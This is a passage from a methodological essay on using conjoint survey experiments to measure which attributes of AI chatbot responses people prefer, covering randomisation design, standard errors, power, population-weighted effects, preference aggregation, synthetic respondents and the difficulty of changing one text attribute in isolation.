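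*Newsalyze* (2021), a conjoint study of ways to make readers aware of bias in news articles, found a small carryover effect. Respondents were about 3% more aware of bias in the second set of tasks than in the first. The researchers had expected people to learn from the task, which is welcome in a study of bias awareness. In a study of preferences, such learning would be a problem because the earlier tasks would influence people's later choices.

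Researchers can also look for carryover by showing people an early pair again later. According to *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), recent work suggests that respondents don't object to rating the same pair twice in quick succession. If many people change their answers, the cause could be carryover or careless reading.

The next assumption is that swapping the positions of the two profiles doesn't change which one a person chooses. We can check this by estimating each AMCE separately for profiles in the first and second positions. The interpreter penalty was 15 points in the first position and 17 in the second, a difference that could again be due to chance ($p \approx 0.48$). Arena's users favoured the answer on the left, so we should expect some violation with AI responses. A general preference for the left doesn't favour responses with a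 source over those without one, because both appear there equally often. However, people who always pick the left-hand answer will pull every effect towards zero.

Finally, the levels must be assigned at random and the positivity condition must hold. The researcher can guarantee both by design, so checking them is mainly a way to catch programming errors and bad luck. Hainmueller and colleagues tested whether the immigrants' attributes predicted how ethnocentric the respondents were. If the computer assigned the attributes at random, they shouldn't, and the test found that they didn't ($p = 0.69$).

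### Forbidding some combinations

Some random profiles make no sense, so researchers exclude them, which political scientists call restricted randomisation. In the immigration experiment, the researchers ruled out doctors and research scientists with no college education, and allowed only immigrants from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia to be escaping persecution.

It changes both what the AMCE means and how to calculate it. Suppose we randomise a response's length and its number of worked examples, but two examples don't fit in 50 words. The other five combinations are equally common, and people choose them at these rates:

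| | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.40 | 0.50 | not allowed |
| 200 words | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The long responses win 53% of the time and the short ones 45%, a difference of 8 points. But some long responses have two examples and no short ones do, so the difference includes part of the effect of examples. To remove that part, we compare long and short responses with the same number of examples. The difference is 4 points both with no examples and with one, so the AMCE of length is 0.04. If the two differences weren't equal, we would average them, weighting each by how common that number of examples is among the cases where both lengths are possible. A regression can do the same calculation if it includes the interactions between length and examples.

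The result doesn't cover responses with two examples, because the experiment has no short version to compare them with. Researchers therefore shouldn't forbid a combination just because it is unusual. Hainmueller and colleagues kept profiles of women who worked in construction and of French immigrants who had once entered the country without authorisation, because such profiles help separate the effects of attributes that usually go together. They then grouped respondents by how many unusual profiles each had seen and found similar effects in each group. Researchers can also make a possible but rare combination appear less often instead of excluding it.

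### Allowing for differences between people

In the source example, the usual formula for a difference between two proportions gives a standard error of 0.035. The formula assumes that the 800 outcomes are independent, but they are dependent in two ways. First, one response in each pair wins only if the other loses. This matters little here, because whether one response cites a source is unrelated to whether the other does. Second, the same people judge several pairs, which can matter a lot.

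Suppose 50 people judged eight pairs each. Half of them like sources and choose the citing response 82% of the time when only one response has a source, while the other half don't care. The overall win rate is still 66%. But another sample of 50 people might include more who like sources. Allowing for this raises the standard error to 0.040 and widens the 95% confidence interval from 0.09–0.23 to 0.08–0.24.

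The correction grows with the number of pairs per person. If the same 50 people judged 80 pairs each, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.011, but the correct one would be 0.025. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend standard errors clustered by respondent, which allow for any pattern of correlation among one person's choices and work well with several hundred respondents. For smaller studies, they suggest a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of respondents, keeping each person's choices together, and measures how much the estimate varies across samples.

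### A design for AI responses

A conjoint experiment on chatbot answers could randomise these five attributes:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Correctness | no errors, or one factual error |
| Length | about 75, 150 or 300 words |
| Format | paragraphs or a bulleted list |
| Sources | none or one |
| Hedging | none, one caveat, or a caveat on every main claim |

There are 72 combinations, and a writer could produce all of them for most factual questions, so the design doesn't need to exclude any. For each task, the computer would draw a prompt and two combinations, and a person or a language model would write the two responses. Writing the responses is the hardest part, because adding a source or a caveat can easily change something else in the text.

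*Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off in the number of attributes. With too few, people may infer the missing ones. For example, if the design left out correctness, they might take a source as a sign that the answer is right, and the measured effect of sources would include the value people place on correctness. If there are too many, people may stop paying attention. The limit seems to be fairly high for profiles in tables, and the chapter's experiment used ten attributes. But respondents have to find these five in running text, so I would not go far beyond six.

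Respondents would choose one of two responses and then rate both. A forced choice makes them weigh attributes against each other and produces data in the same form that developers use to train reward models. Ratings show whether people liked both responses or neither.

Bansak and colleagues cite evidence that online respondents can do 30 tasks without giving noticeably worse answers, but those tasks used tables of short phrases. With the lengths above, ten tasks mean reading about 3,500 words, so ten is more sensible than 30. We should also expect smaller effects than a table would produce. In a Swiss study of citizenship decisions, presenting the same attributes in a paragraph instead of a table shrank the estimated effects but kept their direction. A table that listed "cites a source: yes" might give larger effects, but people would be reacting to a description of a response.

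### Prompts are a sample too

Researchers should sample prompts at random from the population the developer cares about, such as recent questions from users, and assign them to respondents at random. Random assignment prevents the confounding that arises when people write their own prompts, but it also means that some respondents will judge answers to questions they would never ask. People can still value the same response differently, so the AMCE is still an average over their reactions.

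The experiment can cover only prompts for which every level makes sense. For example, if factual errors can't be added to a poem, the researcher would have to exclude requests for poems and limit the conclusions to the kinds of prompts that remain. If a language model refuses to write an incorrect answer to a medical question, the researcher should drop the prompt. Dropping only the incorrect version would leave more answers to medical questions among the correct responses than among the incorrect ones, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

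Citing a source may matter a great deal in an answer about drug interactions and hardly at all in one about how to boil an egg. So if we show everyone the same 20 prompts, the average effect of citing a source depends heavily on which 20 we pick. Recruiting more people doesn't help, and clustering standard errors by respondent doesn't reveal the problem, because all the respondents share the same prompts.

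### How many judgments?

For an attribute with $k$ equally likely levels, the standard error of an AMCE is approximately given by

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{k}{4n} + \frac{s_{\text{people}}^2}{N} + \frac{s_{\text{prompts}}^2}{P}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs judged, $N$ the number of people and $P$ the number of different prompts. The two values of $s$ are the standard deviations of the true effect across people and across prompts. The formula is slightly conservative. For an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors.

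Suppose 400 people judge ten pairs each, which gives 4,000 pairs, and both standard deviations are 0.15. For an attribute with three levels, such as length, the number of prompts makes this difference:

| Different prompts | Standard error | Smallest effect we can expect to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.04 |

All four versions require 4,000 judgments. If every pair gets a new random draw, someone already has to write 8,000 responses, so using a new prompt for each pair adds little work. It also simplifies the analysis, because when no two respondents share a prompt, clustering standard errors by respondent also covers the variation between prompts. If respondents share prompts, the standard errors have to allow for clustering by both respondent and prompt.

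The value of 0.15 is a guess, which a pilot study could replace with an estimate. For simpler cases, *Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments* (Schuessler and Freitag, 2020) derives formulas for the sample size needed to detect AMCEs and interactions. For two attributes with two levels each, detecting an interaction as large as a given AMCE takes about four times as many pairs as detecting the AMCE, because the interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half the data.

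An older rule of thumb, implemented in the software package *mbarnfield/cjpwr*, is that each level should appear at least 500 times and ideally 1,000. Our design is well above that, with each length appearing in about 2,700 responses. But it would also meet the rule with only 20 prompts, so meeting the rule doesn't show that a design has enough prompts.

In simulations, *Subjects, Trials, and Levels* found that significant estimates below 0.03 were often exaggerated or had the wrong sign when the effective sample was under 3,000 or the design had more than 15 levels. The exaggeration arises because smaller estimates don't reach significance. Even with 4,000 prompts, an estimate for length has to reach 0.031 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.02, any significant positive estimate will be at least one and a half times that size.

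The five attributes also give seven comparisons with a baseline level. If no attribute had any effect, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one comparison came out significant. Bansak and colleagues therefore advise researchers to register their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

Researchers who aren't sure how large the effects will be may prefer to check the results as they come in and stop when they have learned enough. With ordinary confidence intervals, this produces too many false positives, because every look at the data is another chance for a fluke. Molitor and colleagues provide wider intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. Researchers can then stop once the main effects are significant, the intervals are narrow enough, or both. In the settings they tried, the chance of stopping early was often above 50%, and the average reduction in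 sample size often exceeded 25%. Their method treats respondents as independent, so it suits the version of this design with a new prompt for every pair, but not the version in which everyone judges answers to the same 20 prompts.

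## Over which responses and which people should the effect be averaged?

An AMCE is an average over responses and people that the researcher chooses. This choice matters when the effect varies across responses or people. For example, lists may help long answers and hurt short ones, or please some readers and annoy others. The choice can then change the size of the AMCE and even its sign.

### Showing rare combinations

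Independent randomisation separates attributes that usually occur together by showing people responses that a chatbot would seldom write. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are complete, half are long, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.8. Its answers then divide up like this:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 45% | 5% |
| Complete | 5% | 45% |

If a computer chooses length and completeness independently, with even odds for each, every combination makes up a quarter of the responses in the experiment. Complete short answers and incomplete long ones then make up half of the responses people judge, though they are only a tenth of what the chatbot normally writes. Some combinations may never occur outside the experiment, such as a complete one-line answer to a seven-part question.

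Researchers could instead keep the chatbot's own mix of answers and compare long answers with short ones separately among the complete and the incomplete. They would then need about 2.8 times as many judgments for the same precision, just as they would with a regression at this correlation. Showing the rare combinations more often than the chatbot produces them avoids this, but a simple average of the results then gives those combinations half of the weight even though they are rare.

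### Uniform and population AMCEs

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) distinguishes two versions of the AMCE. The uniform AMCE gives every combination of the other attributes equal weight. The population AMCE weights each combination by how often it occurs in a target population, which the researcher has to name.

A review of conjoint experiments published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 found that 88% of the articles gave all levels of each attribute the same probability. Fewer than 4% of the studies gave a theoretical reason for their choice of probabilities in the main text.

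Suppose that adding a list raises a response's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points if the response is long and lowers it by 6 points if the response is short. The average depends on how many responses are long:

| Share of long responses | Calculation | Average effect of a list |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 | +2.0 points |
| 90% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 | +8.4 points |
| 20% | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 | −2.8 points |

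Each of the three averages is correct for its own population. A researcher who made both lengths equally likely would report +2, which is too low for a chatbot that mostly writes long answers and has the wrong sign for one that mostly writes short answers.

In general, write $\tau(z)$ for the effect of a list when the other attributes have the combination $z$. The gap between the two AMCEs is

$$\tau_{\text{population}} - \tau_{\text{uniform}} = \sum_z \tau(z)\,\big[p_{\text{population}}(z) - p_{\text{uniform}}(z)\big]$$

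With 90% long responses, this gives $10 \times 0.4 + (-6) \times (-0.4) = 6.4$ points, the difference between 8.4 and 2. The gap disappears if the population is uniform, or if the effect is the same for every $z$. Strictly, $z$ also includes the attributes of the rival response, but the example assumes that the effect of a list doesn't depend on them.

### Estimating the effect for a chosen population

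De la Cuesta and colleagues propose three ways to build the population into the experiment and one way to bring it in afterwards:

| Approach | What researchers must know about the population | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Joint population randomisation | How often every combination of attributes occurs | Nothing about interactions |
| Marginal population randomisation | How often each level of each attribute occurs | No interactions among three or more attributes |
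| Mixed randomisation | How often every combination of the background attributes occurs | Nothing about interactions |
| Model-based analysis | How often each level of each attribute occurs | No interactions among three or more attributes |

Joint population randomisation draws each combination of attributes as often as it occurs in the population, so people see a realistic mix. But this brings back the correlations between attributes, which researchers then have to undo with weights in the analysis.

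Marginal population randomisation draws each attribute separately, at a realistic frequency. If 90% of a chatbot's responses are long and 30% have lists, the experiment uses those percentages and ignores how often the two occur together. This is enough if length and completeness each change the effect of a list independently of the other. If lists help only in responses that are both long and complete, we also need to know how often responses are both. Researchers who know that can draw length and completeness jointly and the other attributes separately.

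The mixed design suits a researcher who cares about one or two attributes. It gives each level of those attributes the same probability and draws the other attributes from their distribution in real responses. To study lists, for example, we could copy the length, tone and completeness of real responses and flip a coin to decide whether each new response includes a list.

Researchers can apply the model-based approach to existing experiments. They fit a regression with every pairwise interaction, then average its coefficients, weighting them by the frequencies in the population. They can repeat the averaging for any number of populations without collecting new data.

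Moving a finished experiment to a different population costs precision, which is easiest to see with weights. Suppose half of the responses in the experiment were long, but 90% are long in the population. Each long response gets a weight of 1.8 and each short one 0.2. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size:

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

Here the effective sample size is 61% of the actual sample size. If we shift five attributes in the same way, it falls to 8%, and to less than 1% if we also reweight the rivals. The regression avoids such extreme weights by assuming that there are no interactions among three or more attributes, but it still has to estimate many pairwise interactions. To reduce the noise, de la Cuesta and colleagues merge levels with similar effects, using half of the data to decide which levels to merge and the other half to estimate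 the AMCE.

### How far the estimates moved

They tried these methods on an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 Americans each saw ten pairs of imaginary candidates with 13 attributes and chose one candidate from each pair. The original analysis found that being a woman made almost no difference to a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen, with a uniform AMCE of −0.09 percentage points.

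The imaginary candidates didn't look much like real politicians. Two thirds of the Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans in the Congress that de la Cuesta and colleagues used as their population. Being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chances by 1.98 points when they gave the candidates the attributes of real Republicans, but raised them by 5.69 points when they used those of real Democrats. For presidential candidates, the uniform AMCE was −2.42 points and hardly changed with either party's attributes, because the effect of gender depended little on the other attributes.

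The candidate's party accounted for less than a fifth of the gap between the uniform and Democratic estimates for Congress, and security policy accounted for about 1.6 points. The rest came from small contributions by many attributes, so forbidding a few implausible profiles would not have fixed the estimate.

We should trust the direction of these changes more than their precision. Nobody had run the experiment with realistic candidates, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with pairwise interactions to the original choices and simulated the new designs as if that model were true. The resulting confidence intervals show how precise a new experiment would be if the model were right. When they analysed the original choices directly, for both offices together, the intervals were about three times as wide. The effect of being a woman was +2.84 points for Democrats (−0.20 to 5.87) and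 −2.87 for Republicans (−6.39 to 0.63), so both intervals include zero. Adding three-way interactions between gender, party and the four policy positions barely changed the results, which gives some reassurance that pairwise interactions were enough.

### Which responses are the population?

The population of AI responses is harder to define than the members of Congress, who are easy to count. It could be the responses an assistant writes today, those a rival's assistant writes, or those the assistant will write after more training. The last is often the most relevant, because developers measure preferences in order to change the responses.

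Suppose that 20% of an assistant's responses are long, and that lists lower a response's chance of being chosen by 2.8 percentage points on average. The developer therefore trains the assistant to use fewer lists. If the same training also rewards length and 90% of responses become long, lists would now raise that chance by 8.4 points on average. The developer's original estimate was an average over the old assistant's responses, so it doesn't apply to the new assistant.

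The separate effects, +10 in long responses and −6 in short ones, are more useful here than any average. From them, a developer can work out that lists help on average when more than 37.5% of responses are long, and that the best policy is to use lists only in long responses. Estimating both effects well requires plenty of responses of each length, so it makes sense to collect data with long and short responses equally probable, even when weighting them equally would give a poor average. This is especially true if the developer doesn't know what the next version's responses will be like. The separate effects can still change if training alters something the experiment didn't vary.

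Even for today's responses, a developer has to ask which ones the change would affect. Suppose half of an assistant's responses have lists, and 90% of these are long. Of the other half, 30% are long. Overall, 60% of responses are long, so the population AMCE of a list is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 6 = +3.6$ points. But the developer can only add lists to responses that don't have them, and the average effect on those is $0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 6 = -1.2$ points. The assistant already puts lists mostly where people like them, so a positive AMCE doesn't mean it should use more lists.

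### What else the reader can tell

The results also depend on how much people know about the options. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Peterson that always showed a candidate's party but varied how many of nine other facts voters saw. Sharing the voter's party raised a candidate's chances by 61.8 points when each of the other facts appeared 20% of the time, and by 38.4 points when each appeared 80% of the time. Most of the drop came from two facts, the candidate's positions on abortion and government spending. Voters seem to have used party partly as a clue to those positions.

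Readers may use a source or a confident tone as a clue to correctness in the same way. Humphreys (2026), in *Taking the con out of conjoints and other musings*, gives a numerical example in which such clues reverse an effect. Put in terms of chatbot answers, suppose that an answer is good only if it is both correct and relevant, and that a source adds nothing in itself. In the reader's experience, answers with a source are always correct and half of them are relevant. Only a third of answers without a source are correct, but three quarters of those are relevant. A reader who prefers whichever answer is more likely to be good will react to a source as follows:

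| What the reader can already tell | Chance that an answer with a source is good | Chance that an answer without one is good | Apparent effect of a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 50% | 25% | +25 points |
| The answer is correct | 50% | 75% | −25 points |
| The answer is correct and relevant | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Each number correctly describes how this reader responds to a source under those conditions, but none of them shows that the reader values sources for their own sake. Two experiments can therefore find different effects of sources just because one of them also told people which answers were correct. An expert who can spot errors and a beginner who can't may also react differently to the same source, even if they want the same thing from an answer.

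Humphreys warns that survey experiments randomise information about a candidate rather than the candidate. An experiment with AI responses can vary attributes such as lists directly, because the reader sees the actual list. Correctness is more like a candidate's honesty, because it affects the choice only to the extent that the reader can detect it.

### An average is not a majority

People also disagree about responses. For example, the PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. An AMCE averages the effect across these people into one number, and researchers have argued about what that number means.

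*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer, even if everyone chooses consistently. This happens because the AMCE combines the direction and intensity of each person's preference.

Suppose responses differ only in format and correctness, and all four combinations are equally likely. Sixty percent of readers care first about correctness and use format to break ties, in which case they prefer prose. The other 40% care first about format and want lists, whether or not the answer is correct:

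| | Share of readers | Ranking, best to worst | How often a response with a list wins | How often a response in prose wins | Effect of a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness first | 60% | correct prose, correct list, incorrect prose, incorrect list | 37.5% | 62.5% | −25 points |
| Lists first | 40% | correct list, incorrect list, correct prose, incorrect prose | 75% | 25% | +50 points |

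The AMCE is $0.6 \times (-25) + 0.4 \times 50 = +5$ points in favour of lists, although 60% of readers prefer prose. The 40% who prefer lists have more influence on the average because format affects their choices more often. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose comparing responses that are otherwise equal. That comparison would favour prose, since lists win only 40% of the time when both responses are equally correct.

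Bansak and colleagues later accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion that the AMCE is uninformative. In an election, the AMCE equals the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote, for the chosen mix of candidates and voters. They argue that the measure should reflect how strongly voters care about an attribute. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if nothing else differed, but candidates always differ in other ways, so handedness would decide almost no votes. Its AMCE would therefore be close to zero, even though a measure of what the majority prefers would make handedness look important.

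They also compare the AMCE to the average effect of a medicine, which can be positive if the medicine saves a few lives but gives most patients mild side effects. The comparison is imperfect because health outcomes have a scale that doesn't depend on the patient's other choices, whereas intensity in an AMCE means how often an attribute outweighs the other attributes in the experiment. A reader who always chooses the response with a list doesn't necessarily gain more from a list than another reader loses.

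This kind of intensity also depends on the responses. If every response in the example were correct, format would decide every choice for both groups. The effect of a list would be −50 points for the majority and +50 for the minority, and the AMCE would change from +5 to −10 points, even though no reader had changed their mind. As an assistant makes fewer factual errors, attributes that used to only break ties can start to decide the choice.

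A developer who wants to know how often a response will win on a site like Arena needs the AMCE, which predicts the number of wins. But a developer choosing one default format for everyone may care more about how many users would prefer each format. Bansak and colleagues warn against reading an AMCE as that number and doubt that a conjoint experiment of the usual size can estimate it.

We would have to classify each person separately, which is difficult. Someone who judges ten random pairs sees about five in which only one response has a list. If they would choose the list 60% of the time, there is a 32% chance that they choose it in two or fewer of the five and seem to prefer prose. *How to Recover Individual Preferences From Conjoint Experiments* proposes a way to estimate a separate effect for each respondent, but the estimates would be noisy with so few choices per person. Asking people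 directly, or showing them many pairs that differ only in format, would be a better way to classify them.

### Comparing groups

When an average hides disagreement, researchers can estimate the AMCE separately for different groups of people. But *When Subgroup Comparisons Mislead* shows that these estimates don't measure how much each group likes an attribute, because an AMCE is always relative to a reference level.

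Suppose experts and beginners judge responses of three equally likely lengths and choose them at these rates:

| Length | Experts | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| 75 words | 40% | 50% |
| 150 words | 55% | 55% |
| 300 words | 55% | 45% |

Experts and beginners both choose 150-word responses 55% of the time, but their AMCEs for 150 words differ because the AMCE is measured relative to a reference level, and the groups choose the shortest and longest responses at different rates. With 75 words as the reference level, the AMCE is +15 points for experts and +5 for beginners, which makes experts seem keener on medium-length responses. With 300 words as the reference level, it is 0 for experts and +10 for beginners, which makes beginners seem keener. Reporting the percentages in the table, which conjoint researchers call marginal means, avoids this problem.

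Measures of interaction between attributes have a similar weakness. According to *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, the relative size of conventional interaction effects depends on which attribute levels serve as the baseline. The paper instead proposes the average marginal interaction effect, whose relative size doesn't depend on the baseline.

### Testing whether an attribute matters at all

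An attribute can matter even when its AMCE is near zero. In the lists example, a list affects every response, but the AMCE is exactly zero if 37.5% of responses are long. Opposite preferences among readers can cancel out in the same way. Searching for these opposing effects one subgroup at a time produces false positives.

Ham, Imai and Janson (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, propose a single test of whether an attribute affects choices in any way, given the others. For response format, it could work like this:

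1. Train a machine-learning model to predict the choices from all the attributes, and calculate how much it relies on format.
2. Replace every response's format with a new random draw, using the same probabilities as the experiment. Leave the other attributes and the recorded choices alone.
3. Train the model again on the altered data and recalculate its reliance on format.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and see how often the altered data produce a value at least as high as the real data.

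If format had no influence on anyone, the real formats would be one more random draw, and the measure of reliance calculated from them would rarely stand out. The test needs no assumption about how people choose, because the researcher knows the probabilities that generated the formats. A poor model makes the test less likely to detect an effect but no more likely to give a false positive. The measure of reliance could even be the average absolute SHAP value, because randomisation removes the correlations that make it misleading in existing preference data.

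Ham and colleagues applied the test to the immigration experiment. The AMCEs had shown no significant difference between immigrants from Mexico and from European countries, and the original researchers had concluded there was little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans. Using the new test, Ham and colleagues found that respondents did treat the two differently. The test doesn't show which respondents did so or for which immigrants, so researchers still need interactions and subgroups to describe the effect. One possible answer comes from an earlier reanalysis of the same data, which found that among respondents who strongly favoured their own ethnic group, the advantage of having a high-skilled job differed between Mexican and European immigrants.

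### Can language models stand in for people?

Estimating effects for many combinations and many groups requires many judgments, which language models supply cheaply. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models used as synthetic respondents give the same results as people. It repeated six published conjoint experiments in 13 versions, on subjects such as immigration, housing, climate agreements and women in politics. Each synthetic respondent received the demographic details of one real participant and chose between the same profiles.

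| What the synthetic respondents had to match | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often chosen profiles had each attribute level | Small distance and high correlation | Met in every version by all five models |
| Direction of the AMCEs | Over 70% the same | Usually met or close |
| Size of the AMCEs | Typical error below 5 points | Often missed |
| Human confidence intervals for the AMCEs | Over 70% of synthetic estimates inside | Rarely met |
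| Each participant's own choices | Accuracy score (F1) above 0.7 | Never met |

The success in the first row means little, because a respondent who chose at random could also achieve it. Hung and colleagues compared the frequencies using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and required it to be below 0.3. Suppose people always chose the response with a source when only one had a source. Then 75% of their chosen responses would have sources, compared with 50% for the random respondent. The distance would be only 0.18, so the random respondent would pass. The correlation test is also easy to pass when some attributes have two levels and others have six, because the random respondent would choose each level about a half or a sixth of the time, much as people do.

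Matching individual choices may be too strict a test, since people might not repeat their own choices if they saw the same pair twice. The failures to match the size of the AMCEs are more informative. An error of 5 points is large, since the median AMCE in a set of 15 well-known conjoint experiments was also 5 points. The standard for the confidence intervals was fair, because about 83% of the estimates from a second human sample of the same size should fall inside the first sample's intervals.

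Synthetic respondents did worse on subgroup results than on the overall AMCEs, and subgroups are where researchers would most like to save money. The estimates also changed from one language model to another, often by more than sampling error would explain, so a researcher could reach a different conclusion by picking a different model. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, usually mattered much less.

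Hung and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, because the models had probably seen the published findings during training. That bound applies to the five models they tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them date from 2024 or 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers left out more advanced reasoning models, partly because of the cost, so we can't tell from the study how well a current model would do.

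For now, synthetic respondents are more useful for a pilot, where they can help researchers spot a confusing task or decide which attributes to include. To test whether newer models can do more, Hung and colleagues suggest running the synthetic version alongside a new human experiment, before the results are public, so that no model can have learned them.

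## Can one attribute of a written response be changed by itself?

A conjoint experiment separates the effects of two attributes by varying them independently. This is easy when a profile is a table, because the researcher can change one cell and leave the others alone. In a written response, changing one attribute can also change others. If a writer makes an answer more formal and it also gets longer, the estimated effect of formality will include part of the effect of length. The extra length is an off-target change, which is a change in any attribute other than the one someone meant to alter when writing or rewriting a text.

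### Describing a response or showing it

Researchers can avoid off-target changes by describing responses in a table instead of showing them. They could ask people to choose between a response that is "detailed, three sources, formal" and one that is "brief, no sources, casual". A computer can set each entry at random, and nobody has to write the responses. But the results show how people react to the words "three sources", and people may react differently to a response with three sources in it, because they may skip the sources or find them irrelevant. A table can also include which response is correct, which people might not have worked out from reading the responses. And someone who reads "detailed" probably imagines a long response, even if the table doesn't mention length.

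*From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) adds that tables may encourage people to judge attributes one at a time, or to look at one or two and ignore the rest. Descriptions still suit some questions. If a chatbot's settings menu offers "concise" and "detailed", users choose between those words before they see any answer. To learn which answers people prefer after reading them, researchers need actual texts.

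### The effect of an instruction

Suppose a language model writes the answers for an experiment, and a coin flip decides whether its prompt includes the instruction "be formal". The difference in how often people choose the two kinds of answer is an unbiased estimate of the instruction's total effect, but not necessarily of the effect of formality, because the instruction may also change other attributes of the text. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, not the attributes inside them.

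Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, show how the two effects are related. Write $Y(t, z)$ for the reader's response to a text, where $t$ is 1 if the text has the attribute and $z$ stands for everything else in the text that matters to the reader. Let $Z_1$ be the rest of the text with the instruction and $Z_0$ the rest without it. If the model always follows the instruction, then

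$$\underbrace{E[Y(1,Z_1) - Y(0,Z_0)]}_{\text{instruction}} = \underbrace{E[Y(1,Z_0) - Y(0,Z_0)]}_{\text{attribute}} + \underbrace{E[Y(1,Z_1) - Y(1,Z_0)]}_{\text{off-target changes}}$$

Suppose that telling a model to be formal raises an answer's chance of being chosen by 6 percentage points. The instruction also leads the model to cite a source in 50% of answers instead of 20%, and citing a source raises the chance by 16 points, as in the earlier example. If the effects are additive, the extra sources account for $0.3 \times 16 = 4.8$ points, which leaves 1.2 points for formality.

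The 6-point estimate is the right one for a developer who plans to put "be formal" in the assistant's prompt, because users will get the extra sources too, but a researcher who wants to know whether a reward model should reward formality needs the 1.2-point estimate, which leaves out the effect of those sources.

Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, work out when a simple comparison gives the effect of an attribute. They call attributes like formality latent treatments because people can change them only by changing the text. The comparison gives the attribute's effect only if texts are randomly assigned to readers and the text's unmeasured attributes either are unrelated to the attribute under study or do not affect readers.

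Their example is negative political adverts, which lower turnout by 11 points if they are about policy and by 5 points if they aren't. Half of all adverts are about policy, so the average effect is −8 points. But only a quarter of the negative adverts are about policy, compared with two thirds of the others, and policy adverts produce higher turnout. Comparing negative adverts with the rest therefore gives −10.7 points, even if the adverts are randomly assigned to voters.

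Fong and Grimmer also reviewed 51 articles in two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% had texts that might differ in some other relevant way, and 97% used only one text per condition.

### Four ways to write the texts

| Method | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Template with a slot | Every word outside the slot | Suits only attributes that fit in a phrase or sentence |
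| Human editing | Whatever the editor manages to preserve | Slow, and editors may change more than they notice |
| Generation from a list of attributes | The prompt and the listed attributes | The model chooses everything else afresh |
| Rewriting by a language model | Most of the original content | The model may also polish, correct or lengthen the text |

Templates give the most control. A researcher can write one answer about exercise and insert or omit a sentence that cites a source, but the version with the source is then one sentence longer. The researcher could add a sentence of the same length to the other version, but readers may react to that sentence too. Templates are also of little use for attributes such as tone, which depend on the wording of the whole answer.

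Tierney and colleagues used human editing to study intellectual humility in political arguments, defined as respecting other views, considering counterarguments and admitting uncertainty. One group wrote 176 humble arguments and 167 that weren't humble, about gun control, climate change or immigration. Another group edited each argument to reverse its humility without changing anything else. A third group of 1,400 people then gave 6,994 evaluations of the 1,830 texts. The analysis compares each original with its own edits, so anything the editors preserved can't explain a difference in ratings. Evaluators rated the humble versions as less aggressive, but also less informative and less persuasive.

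The sample edit in the paper shows how hard it is to change one attribute and keep everything else the same. The original argument demands gun control "immediately", while the humble version asks for it "soon". The softer demand could be considered part of humility, but the edit also lengthened the argument from 25 words to 38.

Editing in both directions solves part of the problem. If editing tends to make a text clumsier, comparing original arguments that lack humility with edited humble ones would make humility look worse than it is. Tierney and colleagues also had editors remove humility from humble originals, so the clumsiness affects both sides about equally. Reber and colleagues address the same problem with language-model edits by rewriting each response twice. But neither approach can separate the effect of humility from the effect of length if humble versions are always longer,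 whichever version came first.

Generating responses from a list of attributes is the easiest method to scale up. Brauner's open-source platform, GenerativeConjoint, released in June 2026, automates it. The researcher enters up to six attributes with two to four levels each and writes a base prompt about the content and style. The platform adds each profile's attributes to this prompt and has a language model write three to five sentences. It can also produce images or an ordinary table. In a trial, 55 people made 440 choices between generated drawings of care robots.

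The five-attribute design for chatbot answers described earlier would fit within these limits. But a survey has only one base prompt, so researchers would need a separate survey for each user question. The platform also creates only one text per profile, so an odd phrase affects everyone who sees that profile. It doesn't automatically check that a text matches its profile, so researchers have to read the texts themselves and regenerate the bad ones.

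### What else changes when a prompt asks for one style?

In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how a simple instruction to use one style changes other attributes of a chatbot's response. They took twelve styles that often appear in the prompts of published chatbot studies, including concise, expert, friendly and detailed. They sampled the opening messages of 200 conversations, half from people asking a chatbot for help and half from everyday dialogue. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B replied to each message both with an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response" and without one.

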